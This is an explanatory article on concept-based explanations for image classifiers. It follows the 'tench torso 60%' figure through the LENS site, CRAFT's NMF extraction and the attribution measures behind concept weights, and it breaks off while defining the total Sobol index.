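# Weighting the visual sub-concepts behind an image classifier's decision

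## What a concept weight is and where the tench figure comes from

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tench", "espresso" or "chain saw". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train the network on labelled photographs instead of describing a tench to it, and the training produces some way of separating tench from everything else. Concept-based explanation is research that tries to recover that way in terms a person can recognise. Researchers break the network's internal representation of a class into pieces (a fin, a scaly texture, a stretch of grass) and compute a weight for each piece, a number that expresses how much it matters to the class. A developer can use the pieces and their weights to check whether a fish classifier relies on the fish or on the person holding it.

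The best-known weight of this kind is for the tench, a freshwater fish. It comes from Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images*, an interview of 27 June 2023 with Thomas Serre, a professor of cognitive science and computer science at the university. According to Serre, the network's concept of a tench includes sets of fins, heads, tails and eyeballs. It also includes the face of a white man, because so many online photographs of tench show a sport fisherman holding up his catch. Serre said the fish's torso "corresponds to 60% of the entire weight of the concept of a tench". He gave no percentage for the face or any other piece. He also said the system is more likely to classify an image with a tench torso as a fish than an image with a white man, which may or may not follow from the 60% figure.

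To understand the number, a reader needs to know what makes up the other 40% and which photographs the total covers. Both depend on how a classifier gets from a picture to an answer.

### How a classifier scores an image

The website that Serre's group built uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures from the web. The usual version has 1,000 classes, and the tench is number 0. Each class is a set of photographs with the same label, so if half the people who photograph tench include themselves in the picture, their faces are part of the tench class too.

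A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one image is that layer's activation. NBIS's teaching notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, explain that early layers usually detect edges and textures, while deeper layers respond to parts and whole objects. ResNet50, a fifty-layer network from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard example, produces 2,048 numbers per image in its penultimate layer, the last one before the scores.

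The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 classes by taking a weighted sum of those 2,048 numbers and adding a constant. It predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all 1,000 results. Each probability therefore depends on all the logits. If the tench logit is 12, the probability of tench is close to 100% when the next-highest logit is 2, but at most 50% when another class also has a logit of 12. So a share of the tench logit is not a share of the probability that the picture shows a tench.

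### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept weights, researchers commonly explained a classification with a heatmap, an overlay that colours each region of a picture by its influence on the class score. The techniques that produce heatmaps are called attribution methods. Some compute how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Others cover or alter parts of the picture and measure how the score changes.

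A heatmap for a photograph of a tench might show a bright patch on the fish's flank. That patch contains the pattern of the scales, the curve of the belly, the olive colour and the fingers gripping the fish, and the heatmap looks the same whichever of them raised the score. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism, that a heatmap shows "where" the model finds its evidence but not "what" the evidence is. Its opening example is a picture of an astronaut that a ResNet50 labelled a shovel, a mistake that a heatmap alone doesn't explain. It also cites several user studies in which heatmaps helped people only marginally or not at all.

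A heatmap also covers only one picture. A developer who wants to know what a network relies on to recognize tench in general would have to look through hundreds of heatmaps and guess what the bright patches have in common. A ranked list of pieces for the whole class is meant to replace that guesswork.

### A piece of a class as a direction

Researchers have to identify the pieces themselves. They look for patterns across many of the 2,048 numbers at once, because a single number can play a part in several unrelated things rather than standing only for fins or only for faces. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A pattern is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, so it is a direction in that space.

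Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, and the direction for "fish torso" was (2, 0, 1) and the direction for "man's face" was (0, 3, 1). A photograph with the activation (4, 3, 3) is then two parts torso and one part face, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). The multipliers 2 and 1 are the coefficients, which express how strongly each concept is present in that photograph. Real activations never fit exactly, and the part that the directions fail to reproduce is the residual. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues find the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates many activations as sums of a few directions and allows no negative numbers.

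The procedure returns only a direction. A person then chooses the name "torso" by looking at the image crops with the highest coefficients for that direction and deciding what they have in common.

The terminology is not settled. Serre calls the pieces of a class "subconcepts", which conveniently leaves "concept" free for the class as a whole. The technical papers call these pieces "concepts". In CRAFT, "sub-concept" refers only to the result of splitting one of these pieces again at an earlier layer. "Finer concept" is a safer term for that result.

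A sub-concept can have a large coefficient and still matter little to the classifier's decision. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. A direction for grass may be essential for reproducing the activations, because the dogs often stand on lawns, yet add little to the St Bernard score. A sub-concept's importance to the decision depends on its contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the class logit in a given image. A weight summarizes these contributions as one number for the whole class, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

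### The LENS website and its percentages

Most people can see these numbers on LENS, a free website for researchers and the general public that Serre's institute at Brown released in 2023, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *LENS*. The site's home page, Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, describes a single model, a ResNet50, and a page for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that shows the class's ten most important sub-concepts. Each sub-concept is represented by a synthetic image, optimised to fit its direction as closely as possible. Clicking on the image brings up real crops in which the sub-concept is strong. For "espresso", the home page lists black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and the cup's handle. It marks the handle as a bias because a drink can be an espresso without one.

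Each sub-concept also has a percentage. According to the home page, a value of 30% means that the sub-concept contributes 30% of the summed logits of all images classified as that class, so "logit share" is a fair name for this measure. Fel and Serre give the same definition in *LENS Project*, the description that accompanies the site's code.

Serre Lab's *LENS Method* describes how the site calculates concept weights. The method starts with the ImageNet images that the network itself assigns to the class, whatever label people gave them, so a carp that the network mistakes for a tench counts towards the tench page. It then uses CRAFT to extract the directions from these images at the last layer before the logits. Because the logit is just a weighted sum at that layer, the method can split each image's logit into contributions from the separate sub-concepts. It then averages those contributions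 over the images.

A small invented case makes the definition concrete. Say the network assigns three photographs to the tench class:

| Photograph | Tench logit | Contribution of the torso | Torso's share in this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All three | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The logit share of the torso is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and averages give the same result (6 out of 10). The torso doesn't supply exactly 60% of the logit in any of the three photographs, and in photograph C it supplies only a quarter. The plain average of the three percentages would be 50%. The class figure is higher because photographs with large logits count for more in the sum, and the torso is strongest in the photograph with the largest logit.

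LENS keeps some of the variation between images that a single percentage hides. For every image, it computes one importance value per sub-concept, then colours the image on a two-dimensional map according to the sub-concept with the largest value. A sub-concept counts as important for the class if it has the largest value in at least ten images.

### Which measure gave 60%?

In the interview, Serre credited the ranking of sub-concepts to CRAFT, and the CRAFT paper uses the total Sobol index rather than logit share. He did not say that the torso has a logit share of 60%. To compute the index, Fel and colleagues scale the coefficients down by random amounts many times and record how much the model's output varies. A sub-concept's index is the fraction of that variation it contributes to, alone or in combination with others.

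The two measures can differ widely for the same image. Suppose three sub-concepts at the penultimate layer contribute 6, 2 and 2 points, which make up the whole logit. The first has a logit share of 60%, but its total Sobol index is about 82%, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. Reading a Sobol index as a share of the score would overrate the leading sub-concept and underrate the rest.

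A third possibility is that the tench figure could be the share of images in which the torso is the most important sub-concept. Fel and colleagues also use this measure in the Holistic paper, where the texture of the peel comes first in 90% of the lemon images. A torso that came first in 60% of tench images would be a sensible finding, though "weight" would be an odd word for it.

The logit share is still the best guess for the measure behind the tench figure. Serre introduced the tench by telling readers they could see its fins, heads and tails on the website, where the percentages are logit shares. His phrase "the entire weight" also suits a share of a total. The text of the CRAFT paper never mentions the tench. But this is inference from context, and anyone who repeats the figure should attribute it to Serre and add that he named no measure.

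The 60% could be checked against the tench page on LENS. A version of such a page is online, Serre Lab's *Tench (0)*, but it is an unfinished template. Its text mentions three important concepts, but the page shows only two. It also lists "XX similar concepts" in other classes, with a placeholder for the name of one of those classes. It gives no percentage and shows no torso. The template seems to be left over from building the site, since Serre Lab's *Lens*, the listing of the site's files, has an "example" folder next to the "classes" folder. The page therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 60%.

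The tench figure and the name "torso" could be checked with a page like Serre Lab's *Basenji (253)*, on an African dog breed, which has ten crops for each of ten sub-concepts. Five of the ten pass the site's test for importance, and the page reports 32 similar concepts in other classes. The sub-concepts are numbered 0 to 9 and have no names. A similar page for tench would let a visitor look at the crops for the leading sub-concept and judge whether "torso" describes them well, or whether "scales" or "fish held sideways" would fit equally well. No such page exists yet, so the interview is the only source for both the figure and the name.

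### The work behind the figure

The idea of a concept as a direction, with a score for its importance, goes back to TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. They collected example images of a concept by hand, trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of those images from the activations of random ones, and took the direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary. Their score measured how the class output changes as an activation moves slightly along that direction. Collecting the images was laborious, and the method could find only concepts that somebody had already thought of. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues removed that step with ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments and groups segments with similar activations, so that each group becomes a concept. ICE, by Ruihan Zhang and colleagues (a preprint of 2020), replaced the grouping with matrix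 factorisation, so that one image region could contain several concepts. But it worked position by position, and could treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. CRAFT, a preprint of 2022 presented at a computer vision conference in June 2023, avoids that problem by averaging over positions first. It also replaced the TCAV score, which ACE and ICE had kept, with the total Sobol index. The Holistic paper of 2023 treated all of these methods as variants of one two-step procedure, extraction followed by scoring, argued for carrying out both steps at the penultimate layer, and presented LENS. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), extends the search for concepts to a newer, general-purpose vision model, DINOv2, and compares which concepts matter for classification, for outlining objects and for estimating depth.

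## Finding the sub-concepts of a class

A ranking can only contain directions that a researcher has already extracted, so the extraction determines what "torso" or "face" can refer to. In both CRAFT and LENS, a researcher collects photographs, takes crops from them, records the network's activation for each crop, and looks for a few directions that can reconstruct all the activations. Other methods change one or two of these steps.

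### Choosing the photographs

CRAFT, like LENS, starts from the photographs that the network assigns to the class. Fel and colleagues do this to explain the network rather than the labelling, and because a set of only correct examples could hide biases and mistakes.

The rule still leaves out images of tench that the network classifies as another fish. For example, if the network regularly misclassifies tench photographed under water, the tench page will have no underwater sub-concept and no sign that one is missing. Anyone who wants to study those errors has to select the images by label and analyse them separately.

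The number of photographs varies a lot between methods. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) found 50 per class sufficient for ACE, which groups image segments. Later work uses hundreds or thousands of images or crops. The CRAFT paper warns that the directions may be worse when a class has very few examples, which is a concern for medical or industrial classifiers.

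### From crops to a table of numbers

A photograph of a tench contains the fish, the angler and the lake, and cutting it into smaller pieces makes them easier to tell apart. ACE divides each photograph along visible boundaries three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. The segments are irregular but the network accepts only rectangles, so ACE fills the rest of each rectangle with a constant value. Fel and colleagues object that this filling can distort the activations. CRAFT instead cuts out random squares and enlarges them to the network's input size. Training on cropped images is common, so a crop is a fairly ordinary input for most current networks.

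Many random squares show only water or half a fin. In the 2026 workshop paper *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use the network's activations to decide where to crop. Their method, ABC, starts from feature maps, which record where in a picture each of a layer's features is strongly active. It groups the maps that are active in similar places, averages each group, and crops a rectangle around the most active segment. This yields three to eight crops of any proportions per photograph and leaves out regions that the network hardly responds to. However, ABC could also leave out a feature that activates the network only weakly but contributes a lot to the class score.

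The network then computes an activation for each crop. In a ResNet50, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in a seven-by-seven grid over the crop. CRAFT averages over the positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers per crop. The activations form a table, A, with one row per crop and one column per number. No entry is negative, because the last operation before the averaging replaces every negative number with zero.

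### Splitting the table into directions

CRAFT approximates A by the product of two much smaller tables:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is the direction of one sub-concept, and each row of U contains the coefficients of one crop. A crop's activation is roughly the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the crop's coefficient for it. (The CRAFT paper uses W where the later Holistic paper uses V.)

NMF adjusts U and V to minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared errors over all entries, without allowing negative numbers in either table. The researcher sets the number of sub-concepts in advance. Fel and colleagues extract 25 per class in all the CRAFT experiments, which reduces the 2,048 numbers for each crop to 25 coefficients. Each class has its own V, so a full set for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would contain 25,000 directions. The space has only 2,048 dimensions, so directions from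 different classes cannot all be linearly independent.

Finding the best possible U and V together is computationally intractable at this scale, so software starts from an initial guess and improves the two tables in turn until the error stops falling. When one table is fixed, finding the best version of the other is a convex problem, meaning that steady improvement always leads to the best answer. The software ends at a solution that no small change can improve, but a different initial guess may lead to different directions.

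The sizes of the coefficients are also partly arbitrary. Doubling the length of a direction and halving all its coefficients leaves their product the same. A coefficient of 2 for the torso and 1 for the face therefore does not mean that the torso is twice as important as the face, or even twice as visible. Contributions to the logit are unaffected because they depend only on the product.

The researcher can analyse a new photograph without repeating the factorisation. They keep V fixed, compute the photograph's activation *a*, and use non-negative least squares to find the non-negative coefficients *u* that minimise ½‖a − uVᵀ‖². In the earlier example, the invented directions were (2, 0, 1) for the torso and (0, 3, 1) for the face. If a new photograph has the activation (4, 0, 1), ordinary least squares gives 1.82 parts torso and −0.08 parts face, and a negative amount of face is hard to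 interpret. Non-negative least squares gives 1.8 parts torso and no face. These coefficients rebuild (3.6, 0, 1.8), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0, −0.8), about 22% of the length of the activation.

### What each method allows in U and V

Fel and colleagues show in the Holistic paper that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve the same problem, A ≈ UVᵀ, but differ in what they allow the two tables, U and V, to contain. They compared three techniques on the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. They report using 16,000 images per class, which is more than ImageNet has, so they were presumably counting crops. Lower values are better for both reconstruction error and instability.

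| Technique | Constraint on U | Constraint on V | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | A single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | None | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Directions of length 1, all perpendicular | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
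| Sparse autoencoder | Computed by a neural network, few non-zero entries | None | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

K-means sorts the crops into groups and uses the average activation of each group as its direction. A crop that shows both a fin and the fingers around it can go into only one group. ACE then discards the crops that lie far from the centre of their group. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a solid group, while grass that appears in only one photograph is discarded. Discarding these crops makes the groups tidier but loses information about rare features.

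PCA finds the directions along which the crops differ most. It rebuilds the activations better than any other technique with the same number of directions, but can overlook whatever all the crops have in common. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA might not identify as important if it appears in every picture of the class. PCA might likewise overlook a fish torso on a tench page. PCA also allows negative coefficients, so it can rebuild an activation by adding too much of one direction and subtracting some of another. It can even produce negative activations, which the layer never produces.

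In NMF, each direction can only add to the total, so directions can't cancel each other out. This favours directions that resemble parts of the picture. One crop can have several sub-concepts, and two directions can share some numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to compute the coefficients directly from the activation, keeping most of them at zero. In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues trained one with ten coefficients and showed its results for the "rabbit" class next to those of the other techniques, but reported no measurements for it.

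The reconstruction error is the size of the residual relative to the size of the activations, like the 22% in the invented example. The Holistic paper defines sparsity as the share of *non-zero* coefficients, but the figures in the sparsity column only make sense as shares of zeros. K-means uses exactly one direction per crop, so a value of 0.95 implies about 20 directions. If NMF also had 20, its 0.44 means that a typical crop has about 11 non-zero coefficients. The average crop is therefore a blend of many sub-concepts, even though the crops that illustrate a sub-concept look clean. To measure instability, Fel and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of the data, paired the most similar ones, and calculated how much the pairs still differed.

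NMF comes second in all three columns, and the authors prefer it as a compromise. K-means is more stable but can't represent mixtures. PCA has a slightly smaller error but returns quite different directions from one subset to the next. Two further measures test whether the rebuilt activations look like real ones. On the ResNet50, NMF ties with K-means on both, while PCA is ahead on one and behind on the other. The authors also prefer NMF because people in earlier user studies found its directions easy to interpret, which none of the five measures tests.

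The number of directions affects the error more than the choice of technique does. PCA's error of 0.54 is about as low as 20 directions can reach, so no other set of 20 would remove most of the residual. Whatever the residual adds to the class score is not part of any sub-concept's contribution.

### Early layers and late layers

Each layer of a network has its own activations, so the researcher also has to choose which layer to record. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. Earlier layers were better at grouping colours and textures, while later ones were better at grouping objects, and they chose a fairly late layer as the best trade-off. In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues repeated their measurements at four depths of a ResNet50, and the last generally gave the best results. The penultimate layer also has the advantage that the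 logit splits exactly into contributions there.

CRAFT also describes a drawback of using a late layer. To separate the classes in its final step, a network gradually moves the activations of all images of one class closer together. Parts that had distinct activations halfway through the network can end up merged, leaving the researcher with a single direction for, say, "fish in a man's hands". This merging may also explain some of the good results at the last layer, because similar activations are easier to reconstruct and different subsets of them are more likely to yield the same directions.

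### Splitting a sub-concept again

CRAFT's recursive step is meant to undo some of that merging. When a sub-concept makes no sense to the person looking at it, they can split it as follows:

1. Rank all the crops by their coefficient for the sub-concept and keep the top 10%.
2. Run those crops through the network again, but record their activations at an earlier layer.
3. Apply NMF to the new activations. Each new direction is a finer concept.

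A class is a group of images that the network brings together at its last layer, so the ordinary extraction of its sub-concepts is already one round of dividing such a group. Fel and colleagues illustrate a second round with the class "parachute", dividing one of its sub-concepts into three finer ones.

Thirty-six machine learning experts and 37 lay people volunteered for tests of whether finer concepts look more coherent to people. In each round of the first test, they saw five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one "intruder" from a different concept, and had to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each person did 15 rounds with the original sub-concepts and 15 with finer concepts.

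| Group | Intruder found, original sub-concepts | Intruder found, finer concepts | p-value | Chose the finer group in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (36) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 | 76.1% |
| Lay people (37) | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 | 75.0% |

The gain is about five or six percentage points in both groups. The difference could easily be due to chance among the experts, and is barely significant at the 5% level among the lay people. So the intruder test supports the claim that finer concepts are at least as coherent as the originals, but it is only weak evidence that they are more coherent.

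In the second test, people saw a crop that belonged both to a sub-concept and to one of its finer concepts, and chose which of the two groups of images it fitted better. They chose the finer group about three quarters of the time, with p below 0.001 in both cases. This result is much clearer statistically but less surprising, because a narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit than the broad group it came from, however the narrower group was selected. Neither test measures whether the network relies on the finer concept when it classifies.

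ACE did far better on its own intruder test. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six images 99% of the time, against 97% for hand-labelled concepts. This doesn't show that ACE's concepts are better than CRAFT's, because the two studies used different networks and images. CRAFT's intruders also came from the same class as the other crops, which makes them hard to spot because crops from one class, such as patches of water, can look alike.

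### Automatic splitting and merging

In CRAFT, a person decides which sub-concepts need splitting and how many to extract. Two methods from 2026 automate parts of this.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, split concepts with sparse autoencoders. They start from a concept embedding model, a network trained on labels for both the final task and concepts such as "contains vegetables". For each concept, the model produces a list of numbers called an embedding. They collect the embeddings of all the images in which the model detects, for example, vegetables, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. Each of the autoencoder's units becomes a candidate for a finer concept, such as onions or carrots. They train a second autoencoder on the images without vegetables to find finer concepts that occur only when vegetables are absent.

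To check the results, Hill and colleagues compared the discovered concepts with labels they had held back from training. On five datasets, the average score was between 0.85 and 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted only concepts that already matched a held-back label reasonably well, so the averages cover only the successful splits and don't show how many units were meaningless. They also say that sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to find meaningful concepts.

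The method also depends on those initial concept labels, which an ordinary ResNet50 never had. Hill and colleagues argue that it should work on any embeddings that contain the finer information, but their evidence is an idealised test in which that information was already perfectly separated. Splitting the "torso" of a plain tench classifier this way would be a new experiment. But sparse autoencoders themselves don't need concept labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the 2025 study of the vision model DINOv2, uses one to extract the model's concepts.

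ABC instead reduces the number of sub-concepts. Bianchi and colleagues run NMF with different numbers of directions, from 7 to 20, and keep the number whose top crops have the most similar activations on average. They then discard any sub-concept whose crops are too dissimilar and merge pairs whose directions nearly coincide, which leaves 4 to 12 sub-concepts per class. The thresholds are rules of thumb that they chose by looking at results.

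Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT in a matching game. Each of 216 participants saw an example crop and picked which of three groups of images showed the same concept. They scored 94.9% with ABC's concepts and 69.3% with CRAFT's. Part of the difference probably comes from the merging, as Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge. CRAFT extracted ten concepts for each class, some of them near duplicates, and participants can't reliably choose between two groups that show the same thing.

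Tidier concepts also make weights harder to interpret. When ABC discards a confusing sub-concept, the network still uses whatever that direction represented. ABC also replaces NMF's directions with new ones, each running from the average activation of random images to the average activation of the concept's crops. These no longer add up to the original activation, so they can't provide logit shares like those LENS reports.

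### How a direction becomes a "torso"

CRAFT gives the person who names a direction three kinds of evidence.

The simplest way to identify a sub-concept is to look at the crops with the highest coefficients for it. Fel and colleagues did this for the class "chain saw" and concluded that the sub-concepts "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

They can also generate a synthetic image by adjusting its pixels until its activation is large along the chosen direction and closely aligned with it, while penalising unnatural patterns. This image contains none of the photographs' incidental details, but it often looks strange and also needs interpreting.

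A concept attribution map shows where a sub-concept appears in a photograph. It's a heatmap for one coefficient instead of the class score, so it can show that the "torso" coefficient comes from the fish's flank and not from the fingers next to it. To draw one, the researcher needs to know how the coefficient would change if a pixel changed. The coefficient is the outcome of a minimisation and has no simple formula, so Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which works out how the coefficients shift with the activation from equations that must hold at the minimum. Ordinary calculus on the network then gives how the activation shifts with the pixels. A slower alternative is to cover one patch of the photograph at a time, solve the non-negative least squares problem again, and record how far the coefficient falls.

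None of this guarantees the right name. People often disagree about what a group of crops shows, even when they agree that it shows something. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On a tench page, that choice of name would affect whether readers think the network looks for anglers or for faces.

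A name can also fit the top crops without describing what raises the coefficient. Bianchi and colleagues examined a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16, an older classifier, had labelled a traffic light. The top crops of the most important sub-concept behind the mistake showed traffic lights hanging from cables, so "traffic light" would have been the natural name. But in the volcano photograph, the map for this sub-concept highlighted electricity cables. The lights and cables always appear together in the top crops, so it is impossible to tell from the crops alone which of them the direction responds to. The same problem arises with a fish torso and the hands that hold it.

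People may also see meaning in sub-concepts that have little. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, and it returned sub-concepts for "chain saw" whose crops mostly shared colours. They count this as a successful check because the trained network gives very different results. But the result also shows that NMF returns directions from any table of activations, whether or not the network has learned anything. Fel and colleagues also warn that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that choosing a label invites confirmation bias.

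Software can now propose names for sub-concepts. Hill and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits an image, to name the sub-concepts they found on ImageNet. They then asked 20 participants whether images showed the named concepts. The participants agreed in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. For randomly selected images, they agreed in 0.9%. The automatic names are therefore far better than chance, but they often don't fit individual images.

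An easy way to check any name is to look at crops with middling coefficients as well as the highest ones. The name usually comes from a handful of crops at the very top, but the logit share covers every image assigned to the class. If the middling crops for "torso" show reeds, wet hands or other fish, "torso" is an inaccurate name for the direction, even though the percentage is still correct.

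## Computing each sub-concept's weight

Once NMF has produced the directions for a class and the coefficients for each photograph, the researcher needs to measure how much each sub-concept matters to the decision. In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues point out that the formulas behind heatmaps can do this if the researcher changes the coefficients instead of the pixels. The researcher rebuilds the activation from the altered coefficients, feeds it into the rest of the network and records the new logit. The paper's appendix lists nine such measures, which can give the same sub-concept different weights and sometimes rank the sub-concepts differently.

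### An invented class of two photographs

Suppose the extraction for tench has found three sub-concepts: the torso, the head and the angler's face. Each unit of coefficient adds 3 logits for the torso, 2 for the head and 1 for the face. The network classifies two photographs as tench. Photograph A, a close-up of the fish, has the coefficients (2, 1, 0). Photograph B, which shows an angler holding the fish, has the coefficients (1, 1, 2). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the constant in the logit is zero and that the directions rebuild both activations perfectly.

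| | Torso | Head | Angler's face | Tench logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits per unit | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Contribution in photograph A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Contribution in photograph B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Sum of both | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Logit share | 60% | 27% | 13% | 100% |

The last row is the measure that LENS reports. Most of the other measures give different percentages for the same two photographs.

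### Directional derivatives and the TCAV score

The directional derivative is the rate at which the class logit *y* rises as one coefficient increases:

Sᵢ = ∂y / ∂uᵢ

In the example it is simply the number of logits per unit, so it is 3 for the torso. Been Kim and colleagues built TCAV on this quantity in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the preprint of their 2018 paper. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images in which the derivative is positive:

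TCAV score = (class images with Sᵢ > 0) / (all class images)

All three sub-concepts have a positive derivative in both photographs, so each has a TCAV score of 100% and the score cannot rank them. The same thing happens at the penultimate layer of real classifiers, where the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The derivative along a given direction is then the same for every image, so the score can only be 100% or 0%. The score shows whether a sub-concept raises or lowers the logit, but not by how much.

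*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a variant, the magnitude TCAV score, which keeps the size of the derivative by averaging it over all images that the network assigns to the class. In the example, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, or 50%, 33% and 17% of their total. This ranks the sub-concepts but ignores how much of each the photographs contain. The face would keep its score of 1 even if no photograph showed an angler. The scores also depend on the arbitrary lengths of the directions, since doubling the length of the torso direction would double its derivative to 6. Scaling every direction to the same length removes this ambiguity.

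In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object instead that a derivative describes only tiny changes around one image, and that the derivatives of large vision networks are noisy. The noise increases with the layer's distance from the output. This is a good reason to distrust TCAV scores from the middle of a network, but it doesn't apply to the penultimate layer, where the derivative is constant. SmoothGrad, which averages the derivative over slightly disturbed copies of the coefficients, therefore changes nothing there. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those derivatives, gives every sub-concept a weight of zero.

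TCAV remains useful for testing a single concept that the user has defined with example images. Such a concept has a direction but no coefficient to multiply by, because it isn't part of a decomposition.

### From slopes to contributions

To find out how much a sub-concept adds to the logit of a particular image, a researcher has to combine the derivative with the coefficient. These are the usual ways to do so:

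| Measure | Formula for sub-concept *i* | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | uᵢ · ∂y/∂uᵢ | The coefficient times the derivative at this image |
| Integrated gradients | (uᵢ − u⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂uᵢ dα, with the derivative at the point u⁰ + α(u − u⁰) | The change in the coefficient times the average derivative on the straight path from a baseline u⁰ to the image |
| Occlusion | y(u) − y(u with uᵢ = 0) | The drop in the logit after removing the sub-concept |

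At the penultimate layer, all of these give the same number if the baseline is zero. Let **w** be the list of tench's class weights, *b* the constant, **v**ᵢ the direction of sub-concept *i* and **r** the residual. The activation is the sum of the directions, each times its coefficient, plus the residual. The logit is therefore

y = (u₁**v**₁ + … + uₖ**v**ₖ + **r**) · **w** + b

= u₁(**v**₁ · **w**) + … + uₖ(**v**ₖ · **w**) + **r** · **w** + b

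The coefficient uᵢ appears in only one term, and **v**ᵢ · **w** is a fixed number (3 for the torso). The results follow directly:

- For gradient × input, the derivative of *y* with respect to uᵢ is **v**ᵢ · **w**. Multiplying it by the coefficient gives uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**).
- For integrated gradients, the derivative is **v**ᵢ · **w** at every point on the path, so its average is also **v**ᵢ · **w**. The coefficient rises from 0 to uᵢ, and the product is again uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**).
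- For occlusion, setting uᵢ to zero deletes one term and leaves all the others in place. The drop is the deleted term, uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**).

So a sub-concept's contribution is its coefficient times the product of its direction and the class weights. For the torso in photograph A, that is 2 × 3 = 6. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Marco Ancona and colleagues prove the same equivalence for linear models in general. They also show that removing several inputs together lowers the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. Removing the torso and the head from photograph A therefore lowers its score by 8 logits, to zero.

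### A stray factor of one half

The appendix to the Holistic paper gives a different result for integrated gradients, ½ · uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**). The ½ is a mistake in the derivation. The definition earlier in the same appendix uses the derivative of the logit *at* the point α**u** on the path, which is **v**ᵢ · **w** for every α. The derivation instead differentiates the logit of α**u** with respect to **u**. This adds a factor of α, whose integral from 0 to 1 is ½.

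The example confirms that the ½ is wrong. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, the contributions must add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. In photograph A, that difference is 8. The standard formula gives 6 + 2 + 0 = 8, while the version with the ½ gives only 4.

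The factor of ½ doesn't change a ranking, or percentages calculated by dividing each contribution by the sum of all of them. But if someone divides by the real logit instead, the torso's share comes out at 30% rather than 60%. The mistake probably didn't affect the paper's experiments, because Fel and colleagues say they approximated the integral numerically, with 30 points along the path. Anyone who copies the closed formula into their own code should leave out the ½.

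RISE, a measure in the same appendix, ranks the sub-concepts correctly but gets their proportions wrong. It calculates the average output when one sub-concept is fully present and random masks weaken all the others. At the penultimate layer, this average equals the constant, plus half the total of all contributions, plus half the sub-concept's own contribution. In photograph A, the torso gets 7, the head 5 and the face 4. The order is correct, but the face gets 25% of the total even though the photograph contains no face. So a proof that a measure produces the best possible ranking doesn't justify reading its values as shares.

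### The total Sobol index

CRAFT's measure doesn't need derivatives, because it relies on scaling the coefficients down at random. The multipliers lie between 0 and 1. If M is the list of multipliers and M₋ᵢ is the same list without the one for sub-concept *i*, the total Sobol index is

Sᵢᵀ = E[ Var(y given M₋ᵢ) ] / Var(y)

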